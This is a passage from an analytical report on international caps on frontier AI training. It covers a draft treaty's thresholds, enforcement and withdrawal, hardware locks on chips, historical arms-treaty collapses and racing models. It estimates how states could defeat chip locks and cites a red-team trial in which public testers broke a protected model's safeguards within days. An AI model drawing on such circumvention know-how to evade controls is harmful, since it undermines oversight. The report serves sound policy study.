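The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the cap that A and B agreed and a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also prohibits using more than 10^23 operations to train existing models further, because many models above the main limit are already public and nobody can recall them. Developers could train freely below 10^22 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approved methods and written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days.

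Such a low limit gives the other parties more time to respond. The draft requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. In five days, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations at the speed assumed earlier. That is 17 times the limit, but the site would need 145 days to match the estimate for Grok 4, so the coalition would have months to act if danger begins somewhere above that level.

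That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years B could match the 145-day run in 16 days. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, probably its most controversial feature after the use of force.

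#### Non-parties, enforcement and withdrawal

Countries that stayed outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Parties could keep using chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues hope this benefit, along with pressure from the two strongest powers, would persuade nearly every country to join. They think a deal that bound only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up.

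If consultation fails, the Executive Council can order more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state may take such action against another state, whether or not that state is a party, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty's rules. Except in emergencies, the acting state must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action is measured.

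The draft lets a party leave under the usual "extraordinary events" clause, but the party must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, it can still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. The argument for such harsh terms is that without them a country could join, build up a chip industry with the coalition's approval and then leave with it. But the terms could also lead a government that thinks it might change its mind to refuse to join, or to hide some chips in case it leaves.

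#### The main objections

The Executive Council decides by consensus, which is a serious weakness if the dispute is between its two founding members. If the United States suspected China of cheating, China could block the inspection, the finding of a violation and the council's penalties. The United States could do the same if China suspected it. Either could still impose its own sanctions or attack without a council vote. The council would review the attack later, but the attacker could block any criticism. The draft treaty partly makes up for these vetoes by giving both governments all the information its technical body collects, so that each can reach its own judgment.

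A treaty also can't take away the rights of a country that never signed it. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that superintelligence would be so dangerous and arrive so fast that states may have to act first. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run is an armed attack. C could regard a strike on its data centre as aggression, whatever the parties had promised each other.

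The most serious objection is to using force against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Suppose state A believes that state B's AI project has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that bombing it would reduce that chance to 5%. If A considers a nuclear war equally bad, the attack makes sense only if it has less than a 5% chance of starting one. B can make that chance look higher by putting its forces on alert, and A may then decide to do nothing.

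The best argument for including force is that states would consider it anyway, and an open rule could make their behaviour more predictable. Under the draft, B would know in advance which activities could provoke an attack and how to end one. Data centres are also easier to disable without mass casualties than most military targets. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understand the danger to accept this.

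That expectation leaves a gap in the argument. If B's leaders believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would have little reason to build it, and A would rarely need to threaten them. The threat is meant for leaders who don't believe this about superintelligence, and those leaders are the most likely to treat a strike as an ordinary act of war. B's promise not to retaliate gives little reassurance either, since B would already have broken the treaty's central promise.

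Scher and colleagues concede that their plan has other drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets and creating powers that governments could abuse. The plan may also be too permissive, because it leaves the chips intact. If the coalition destroyed them and closed the factories, a breakout might take a decade or more instead of months, but they preferred to preserve the benefits of today's AI.

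### Would chips that refuse forbidden work be safer?

Another option is to let states keep their chips but build in a device that blocks forbidden training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, compares this with an agreement that relies on verification alone.

Under verification alone, inspectors can report what B's chips are doing but can't stop them. If the agreement ends on Monday, A and B can both have all their chips doing forbidden work by Tuesday. The paper warns that this could produce a sudden and very dangerous race. With blocking hardware, the parties could change the chips' rules only if all of them, or a large share, signed the change. A state that left would still have chips that couldn't train an oversized model, so it would have to make or obtain others. Its rivals would see it doing so and could respond.

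B might try to remove the device. If two technicians needed a day to free one chip without triggering its defences, 200 technicians would need almost three years to free 100,000 chips. B could also replace the chips, which would take ten months if a secret factory made 10,000 unrestricted chips a month. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the hardware could slow a breakout considerably if B had to defeat it one chip at a time.

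However, a flaw in the software could unlock every chip overnight. Chips that B had hidden before the agreement would not have the device, and even under the AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate, more chips would remain untraced than B needs. Blocking hardware therefore still depends on finding old chips and watching factories. States could also divide chip production so that none could make advanced chips alone, which would make chips much harder to replace.

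Aarne and Petrie conclude that blocking hardware, despite its advantages, would probably make an agreement less stable than verification would. If one side secretly defeats the device, it can use its chips freely while the other side's are still locked, so it may build up a large lead before the other side can unlock its own. Under verification alone, the other side can respond as soon as it discovers the cheating.

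They support this with a simple model. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Let c be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Defecting pays only when

W × (1 − c) × p > 1.

With W = 1.5 and c = 10%, p has to be above 74% for defecting to be worth more than restraint. If verification exposes cheating quickly, p might be 60%, and defecting would be worth only 0.81, compared with 1 for restraint. If B has found a secret way to unlock all its chips, p might be 90%, and defecting would be worth about 1.2. The result depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as restraint, the threshold for p falls to 56%, and even the 60% chance under verification is enough to tempt B.

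The danger of a sudden collapse also makes one less likely. If the race after a failed verification agreement carried a 30% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, the threshold for p would rise from 74% to 95%. An agreement that relies on verification may be less likely to break but more dangerous if it does. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. Detection would then come too late, and blocking hardware would be the steadier choice. They didn't consider this plausible in 2025.

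### How easily should a state be able to leave?

A state may also want to leave without having cheated. Finke's design makes this much easier than the MIRI draft does, because the notice period is four months instead of 12 and parties could keep their chips.

Finke set the notice period at four months to match the record for building a frontier data centre. If C, previously far behind, obtained enough chips for a run at the cap and started building a site for them, a party that gave notice the day construction began would be free of its obligations when the site opened. Finke also found that the quickest *planned* construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, which would have given the same notice period as the MIRI draft.

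Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites, so most require longer notice. New START required three months, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires 12. The 2017 treaty also keeps a party bound until the end of any armed conflict it is involved in, so the party can't leave when it may be most tempted to.

A longer notice period gives more protection to the states that remain and less to the state that wants to leave. The table shows both effects, assuming that A already has a site with 100,000 H100s and needs six months after leaving to train and finish a model of 5 × 10^26 operations, and that C needs four months to build its site, then six more for the same work.

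| A's notice period | Warning that B gets before A has its model | A's position if it gave notice on the day C started building |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 4 months ahead of C |
| 4 months | 10 months | Level with C |
| 12 months | 18 months | 8 months behind C |

With 12 months' notice, A could lose its lead by joining, through no fault of its own, so a cautious government might refuse to sign. With four months' notice, A takes a smaller risk by joining, but B gets eight months less warning if A leaves simply because it wants to race. The notice period would matter even more if A had more chips. With a million H100s, A could finish the same work about six weeks after leaving, so nearly all of B's warning would come from the notice period.

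Finke's calculation depends on A noticing C's project on the first day. If A noticed three months late, it would finish three months behind C even with the shorter notice period. Finke also warns that construction may get faster, especially if a lower cap means smaller sites are enough. One compromise would be to normally require 12 months' notice, but only four months' when inspectors confirm that a non-party is building a large site. The parties would then have to trust the inspectors' judgment about a country that inspectors may not be able to enter.

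#### When should the limits end?

None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed has a success condition that would end the whole treaty. During the five years of Finke's agreement, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, and the parties would have to accept them. Finke borrows this approach from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which began with research and left specific limits for later. With AI, the limits would come first because the technology develops so much faster, and the parties would work out later how to relax them.

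Finke wants the conditions for raising the cap to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, but each candidate condition has problems. If the cap could rise only after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. Requiring all the major powers to join a single global AI project first would let any of them keep the cap in place by refusing. Tests of the AI systems can also mislead. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

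If the parties can't agree on conditions in time, the cap ends unless they choose to extend it. That favours any party that wants to race, because it can reject every proposal and wait for the cap to end. In the MIRI draft, the cap has no expiry date and the Executive Council can relax it only by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore keep it in force long after the other thought the danger had passed.

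## What happened when earlier arms agreements were broken or abandoned?

States have tried most of the arrangements people now propose for AI, including long and short notice periods, intrusive inspections and no inspections. Six arms agreements, the oldest from 1922, give some idea of how these arrangements work once a party cheats or wants to leave.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

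The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its parties may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its own biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation founded in the early 1970s, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime mobilisation.

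In April 1979, outsiders got a strong clue that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then the convention had been in force for more than 14 years. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

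Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in private and arranged visits to suspect sites, but the visits petered out in the 1990s and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The parties then negotiated for years over adding inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its drug companies' secrets and its own defensive research. According to Finke, the United States and Russia still accuse each other of breaking the convention, but none of the 189 parties has ever withdrawn.

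The discovery that the Soviet Union had cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention didn't start a race in biological weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969, before the convention existed, because it thought they added little to its nuclear forces. The Soviet cheating was frightening, but it didn't give American generals a reason to want the weapons back.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

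In February 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty would last until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for all five by giving two years' notice, without having to state a reason.

There was some cheating on the size of individual ships, but the treaty also had a loophole. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not how many a navy could have, so the navies shifted their competition to cruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan closed the loophole with another treaty in 1930.

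Many Japanese officers resented a ratio that held their fleet to 60% of the American one. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits expired two years later. Other countries knew at once that Japan was leaving, but not what it planned to build. Its naval staff had already asked for designs of a far larger battleship that October. Japan laid down the resulting ship, the *Yamato*, in November 1937 and built it behind screens. It was about 65,000 tons, but the US Navy didn't establish its true size until after the Second World War.

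Britain, France and the United States responded with a new treaty in 1936 that allowed them larger ships and guns if Japan did not join. In 1938 they used this provision to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. The US Congress also authorised a 20% larger fleet that year and a further increase of about 70% in 1940, after France fell to Germany.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

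North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites. Article X of the treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice under the usual "extraordinary events" clause.

Inspections in North Korea didn't start until 1992. North Korea had declared one small batch of separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, but the inspectors' samples suggested several batches going back to about 1989. About three years passed before anyone found the discrepancy, most of that time before inspections began. When the agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. It suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have taken effect.

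The United States responded with a deal in 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze held for eight years. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and the deal collapsed.

North Korea announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003. It said this would take effect the next day, because it had already served 89 days of notice in 1993. Finke notes that it cited American hostility and a resolution by the inspection agency. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. North Korea has carried out five more tests since, and outside analysts estimated in 2025 that it had around 50 warheads.

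North Korea is the only party to have used Article X, the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its departure has not brought down a treaty with about 190 parties. South Korea and Japan could have built nuclear weapons in response, but they had American protection and chose to stay in the treaty.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. If neither side could block the other's missiles, neither would gain much by striking first or need extra missiles to get through the other's defences. After a 1974 amendment, each side could defend one site with up to 100 interceptors, but neither could defend its whole territory.

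The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived its clearest violation, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to take it down. The treaty ended when the United States lawfully withdrew. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty stopped the United States from protecting itself against missiles from terrorists or rogue states.

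Russia's first response to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was mild. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but didn't treat it as an emergency. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement that had never taken effect and would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. But three weeks earlier, Putin and President George W. Bush had signed another treaty to cut their countries' deployed nuclear warheads by 2012.

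By 2017, the United States had built 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty allowed at a single site. Russia seems to have worried more about what might come next. In 2018, Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, one of these weapons, the Sarmat heavy missile, is years behind schedule, and its successful flight test in May 2026 was the first known since April 2022. They think Russia is modernising its nuclear forces partly because it has long feared American missile defence, but also because of concerns about prestige, parity and its weaker conventional forces.

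### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. The right to inspect ended in 2001, as scheduled.

In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, that was banned by the INF Treaty. American officials later described how Russia had concealed the missile's purpose. Russia fired it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for some kinds of missile, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked illegal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The tests began in the late 2000s, at least four or five years before the public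 accusation.

Russia denied the charge and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. After years of fruitless talks, the United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. It also wanted to match China's missiles in Asia, a reason unrelated to Russian cheating. China was never a party to the treaty and had built many missiles of the type it banned.

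The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has also used the 9M729 missile there, based on images of debris that appeared in early 2026. The debris confirms that the 9M729 exists, but it can't prove how far Russia had tested it while the treaty was in force.

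### New START

New START, between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts it as the eighth strategic arms agreement between the two countries since 1972. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. A separate limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers whether or not they were in use, to make it harder for either side to exceed the treaty's limits quickly.

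Both sides said they had met the limits by 2018, but Russia disputed how the United States had done so. According to *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the United States had excluded 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers, saying it had converted them so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia called this illegitimate and claimed the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit.

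#### From suspension to expiry

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He argued that Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits but stopped sharing data on its forces, and the United States then withheld its own data.

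In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. After that, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded it on a large scale. If there was a violation, it may never be possible to establish when it happened.

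In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits, without verification, for a year after it expired. President Trump first said the offer sounded like a good idea, then turned it down. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The United States argued for letting New START lapse because it covered the wrong weapons and too few countries. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's head of arms control, pointed to China's build-up and to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty never limited (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) also defends Trump's decision and notes the administration's complaint that Russia was already violating the treaty.

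Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that one more year of limits wouldn't have stopped America from preparing for a larger Chinese arsenal. She argued, in testimony quoted by the defence site TWZ, that it would have spared America a rapid Russian build-up in the meantime. Her argument seems the better one for that year, since the United States could have watched by satellite for a large increase, but it weakens the longer the limits continue without inspections.

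#### What the two sides have done since

Both sides can exceed the old limits without building new warheads, because they kept thousands in storage. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, estimated in *The Aftermath* how many each could add.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | How long it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 available | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
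| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Probably several years |

Neither government is known to have done this on a large scale by early December 2026. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said within a week of the expiry that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did (CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026)). According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia appears to have stayed below them, but they expect outside estimates to become less reliable without official data.

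The United States has made no similar promise and has been preparing to expand its nuclear arsenal. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported in February that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. In March, the Air Force tested a land-based missile with two unarmed warheads, although its deployed missiles carry one each (Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*). Congress has also allowed the Air Force to restore nuclear weapons to the 30 B-52s that now carry only conventional ones, but hasn't required it to, according to Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*. In October, Balzer was still arguing in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) that the administration would be right to add warheads.

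In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found no arms control dialogue under way six months after the expiry. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and accepted no limits, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that nuclear arms talks would resume (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026)).

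### Cheating and lawful exit

A treaty can survive large-scale cheating. The Soviet biological programme was probably the worst violation in the history of arms control, yet the Biological Weapons Convention is still in force and nearly every state belongs to it. Its survival preserved the rule for other states, though it didn't protect anyone from Soviet anthrax. It also meant that Yeltsin could end the programme, at least officially, by promising to obey a treaty that Russia had already joined.

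Lawful exits have done as much damage to treaties as cheating, and often more. Japan's notice freed all five navies from their limits. The American withdrawal from the missile-defence treaty also ended Russia's commitment to START II. In both cases the departing state followed the withdrawal clause, so the others had no breach to punish. The comparison is less clear if measured by the danger of the weapons, since 44 interceptors threaten far fewer people than a secret anthrax factory.

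The outcome seems to depend most on whether the other parties still want to keep the rule after one has broken it or left. South Korea and Japan still preferred to have no nuclear weapons, and the United States had no use for biological ones. A cap on frontier AI would be weaker because many companies and governments would want larger models even if nobody had cheated.

A suspension falls between these cases. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would still observe the treaty's limits, but it ended the verification that let the United States check them. The number of deployed weapons probably changed very little over the next three years, but confidence in the count fell, and American critics of the treaty gained a good argument for letting it expire.

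### Did collapse cause the build-ups?

In four of the five cases where a rule lapsed or lost a party, a state then openly did something the rule had forbidden. The collapse may not have caused the build-up, because some states acted very soon afterwards and preparation had usually started while the rule was still in force.

| Agreement | When the rule ended | First open step beyond it | Gap | Earlier preparation |
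|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 31 December 1936 | Japan lays down the *Yamato* | 10 months | Design work from October 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, for North Korea | January 2003, disputed | First nuclear test | 45 months | Plutonium separated from about 1989 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 13 June 2002 | Work on interceptor silos in Alaska | 2 days | Successful interception test in 1999 |
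| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 2 August 2019 | American cruise missile test | 16 days | Congress funded research in 2017 |
| New START | 5 February 2026 | None confirmed by early December 2026 | | Warheads kept in storage throughout |

No country can design and test a missile in 16 days, so the wish to build the weapon came before the withdrawal. In the case of missile defence, that wish was the reason for withdrawing. The treaties were real obstacles, so ending them mattered, but the build-up had earlier causes.

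Hostility between states may also have caused both the collapse of these treaties and the build-up that followed. Japan's ambitions in China led it to seek a larger fleet and turn away from agreements with the United States. The war in Ukraine similarly damaged New START while giving Russia and NATO new reasons to arm. Anyone who compares arsenals before and after such a treaty ends will therefore overestimate how much its end contributed to the build-up.

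Comparing a state's missile production before and after a treaty ends can overstate or understate the effect of the collapse. Suppose a state built 20 missiles a year before the treaty ended and 30 a year afterwards, which suggests that the collapse added 10 a year. If the state had planned to build 28 anyway, the collapse added only two. But if it had raised production from 12 to 20 because it expected the treaty to end, the collapse and the expectation of it together added 18.

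In the nuclear case, much of the growth began before February 2026. The American programme to replace bombers, missiles and submarines dates from 2010, the year New START was signed, and China has nearly tripled its arsenal in six years, according to a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*. China was never bound by New START. Russia also began replacing its Soviet-era forces decades ago. In August, Digi24's *Mișcare strategică a Pentagonului* described a draft American strategy that would give more weight to short-range nuclear weapons, but the treaty didn't restrict those weapons.

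Better evidence comes from weapons that a treaty clearly prevented. While the battleship limits lasted, no party started a ship near the size of the *Yamato*, and Japan began building it within a year of their end. By contrast, nuclear forces have not surged since the legal limit on them ended in February 2026, which suggests that the limit was only one of several restraints, along with cost, crews and shipyard time. The American programme is already late, and its new land-based missile was at least 81% over budget by 2024. But only ten months have passed, and adding warheads to a whole force of land-based missiles would take years.

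Broader studies of treaties offer only limited guidance on arms agreements. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements registered since 1945, a small share of the times states have joined one. That low rate is little reassurance, because one major power's exit can end an agreement for everyone. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, reviewed 224 studies of what treaties achieve. It found consistent success only in trade and finance, and enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to improve results elsewhere. Most of those studies dealt with subjects other than weapons, such as trade, human rights and the environment.

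The six cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Including treaties that held would make the record look better.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Private companies build most frontier AI, and they would stay in business after an agreement banned their next product. They have their own money and customers, and they could lobby for withdrawal from the first day of a cap. Shipyards in 1922, by contrast, built battleships only when a navy ordered them, so a government could stop construction by cancelling its orders. The closest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern for drug companies' trade secrets helped defeat proposed inspections.

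AI also develops much faster than any technology in these cases. The four or five years between the first 9M729 tests and the public accusation is seven or eight times as long as the present American lead in AI. Two years' notice was useful to naval planners because a battleship took about four years to build. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time, which is why the notice periods proposed for AI are so much shorter. Nuclear forces also grow in stages, with bombers ready in days and land-based missiles in years, so a rival has time to notice, but a company could switch an existing data centre to forbidden training almost at once.

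Limits on AI would also differ from earlier arms limits in what they cost the parties. The battleship treaty saved its parties a great deal of money, and the United States shut down its one permitted missile-defence site in 1976 because it wasn't worth running. Finke assumes that unrestricted AI would bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth, in which case a cap would mean giving up part of that growth. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a milder version of this problem by promising its members help with civilian nuclear power. An AI agreement could similarly share the benefits of permitted models, but its members would still lose the benefits of the models it forbade.

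Software is also far easier to copy than a weapon. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte if each takes one byte, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it to another country in 13 minutes. Inspectors could confirm that 2,692 missiles were gone by watching soldiers destroy them, but they would have no similar way to confirm that B had deleted its last copy of a forbidden model. B would still need many chips to make much use of the copies, so a government trying to restore an AI agreement after a breach would do better to account for the chips than to demand proof of deletion.

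## How would an AI race change after a framework broke down?

The United States and China already compete hard in AI, with no agreed limit to slow them. If today's frameworks collapsed, the two governments would lose little more than a dialogue and an incident channel, and the race would probably go on much as before. Losing a working cap, like the one between A and B, would change the race more. Even then, the collapse would cause only part of the danger that followed, as with the arms treaties.

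### What a collapse would add

A and B would soon no longer know how much computing power the other had. Say inspectors last counted 100,000 chips in B, and B could at most double its stock every six months. A year later, A would know only that B had between 100,000 and 400,000. Cautious planners in A would prepare for 400,000, and planners in B would likewise prepare for the most A could have. Each side might then build far more than it would if it still knew the other's total.

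They would also lose trust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop, while each advance raises the chance of a disaster that ruins both. Once the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out only after a long delay, racing forever can become self-sustaining, because a company that stops alone waits too long for its rival to follow. And if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, every outcome ends in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to states. A framework's collapse would make both problems worse, because A could no longer quickly see what B was doing and, if B had cheated, would have reason to think that B never meant to stop.

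The side that leaves first may have prepared before leaving. A could collect training data, test its methods on small permitted runs and sign power contracts before it gave notice, then start a run larger than the framework allowed on the day its obligations ended. If B needed two months to get ready, A would gain two months, which is a large part of the current lead of about seven months. B can foresee this, so even a rumour that A was leaving could lead B to start preparing too.

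Finally, safety checks would put the leader at greater risk of being overtaken. If A needs 12 weeks to test a model properly and believes B is four weeks behind, a full test gives B time to move ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing leaves less time for research on controlling AI, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to do that research together.

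In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. Players in a simplified game aren't governments, but the result suggests that losing information about rivals could make a race less safe. After a framework collapsed, two rival states could both believe they were behind, and both might then lean towards unsafe development.

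### How racing trades away safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented a simple model of this pressure in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | How much capability matters compared with risk-taking |
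| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

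Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If team A cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.7, or about 0.42. Team B has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each expects 0.25. A team that then cut to 0.4 would expect only 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, so both stay at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster. If both had chosen complete safety, each could have expected 0.5, twice as much.

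In general, teams that know nothing about capability choose s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if all of them know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
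| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger. Each of five teams has only a 20% chance of winning, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster than if it had fewer rivals. But a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning by just as much. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

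Knowing each other's capabilities raises the danger because teams can tell when the race is close. Suppose everyone knows that A's capability is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, and enmity is 1, meaning that B gets nothing if A succeeds. B would then accept almost any risk to win. To stay ahead, A has to lower its safety level to 0.1, where B could overtake only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 90%. If B's capability were 0.2, A could keep its safety level at 0.7. Close races are more common than lopsided ones in this model, so the average risk is high.

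This does not clearly count against inspections, because the harmful knowledge in the model is about how capable a rival is, and inspections under a cap mainly show whether the rival is holding back. After a collapse, A and B could still see from public test scores how close they were, but neither would know whether the other was showing restraint. The collapse could also increase enmity. In the model, when two teams know nothing about capability, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from zero to 50%.

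#### What the model leaves out

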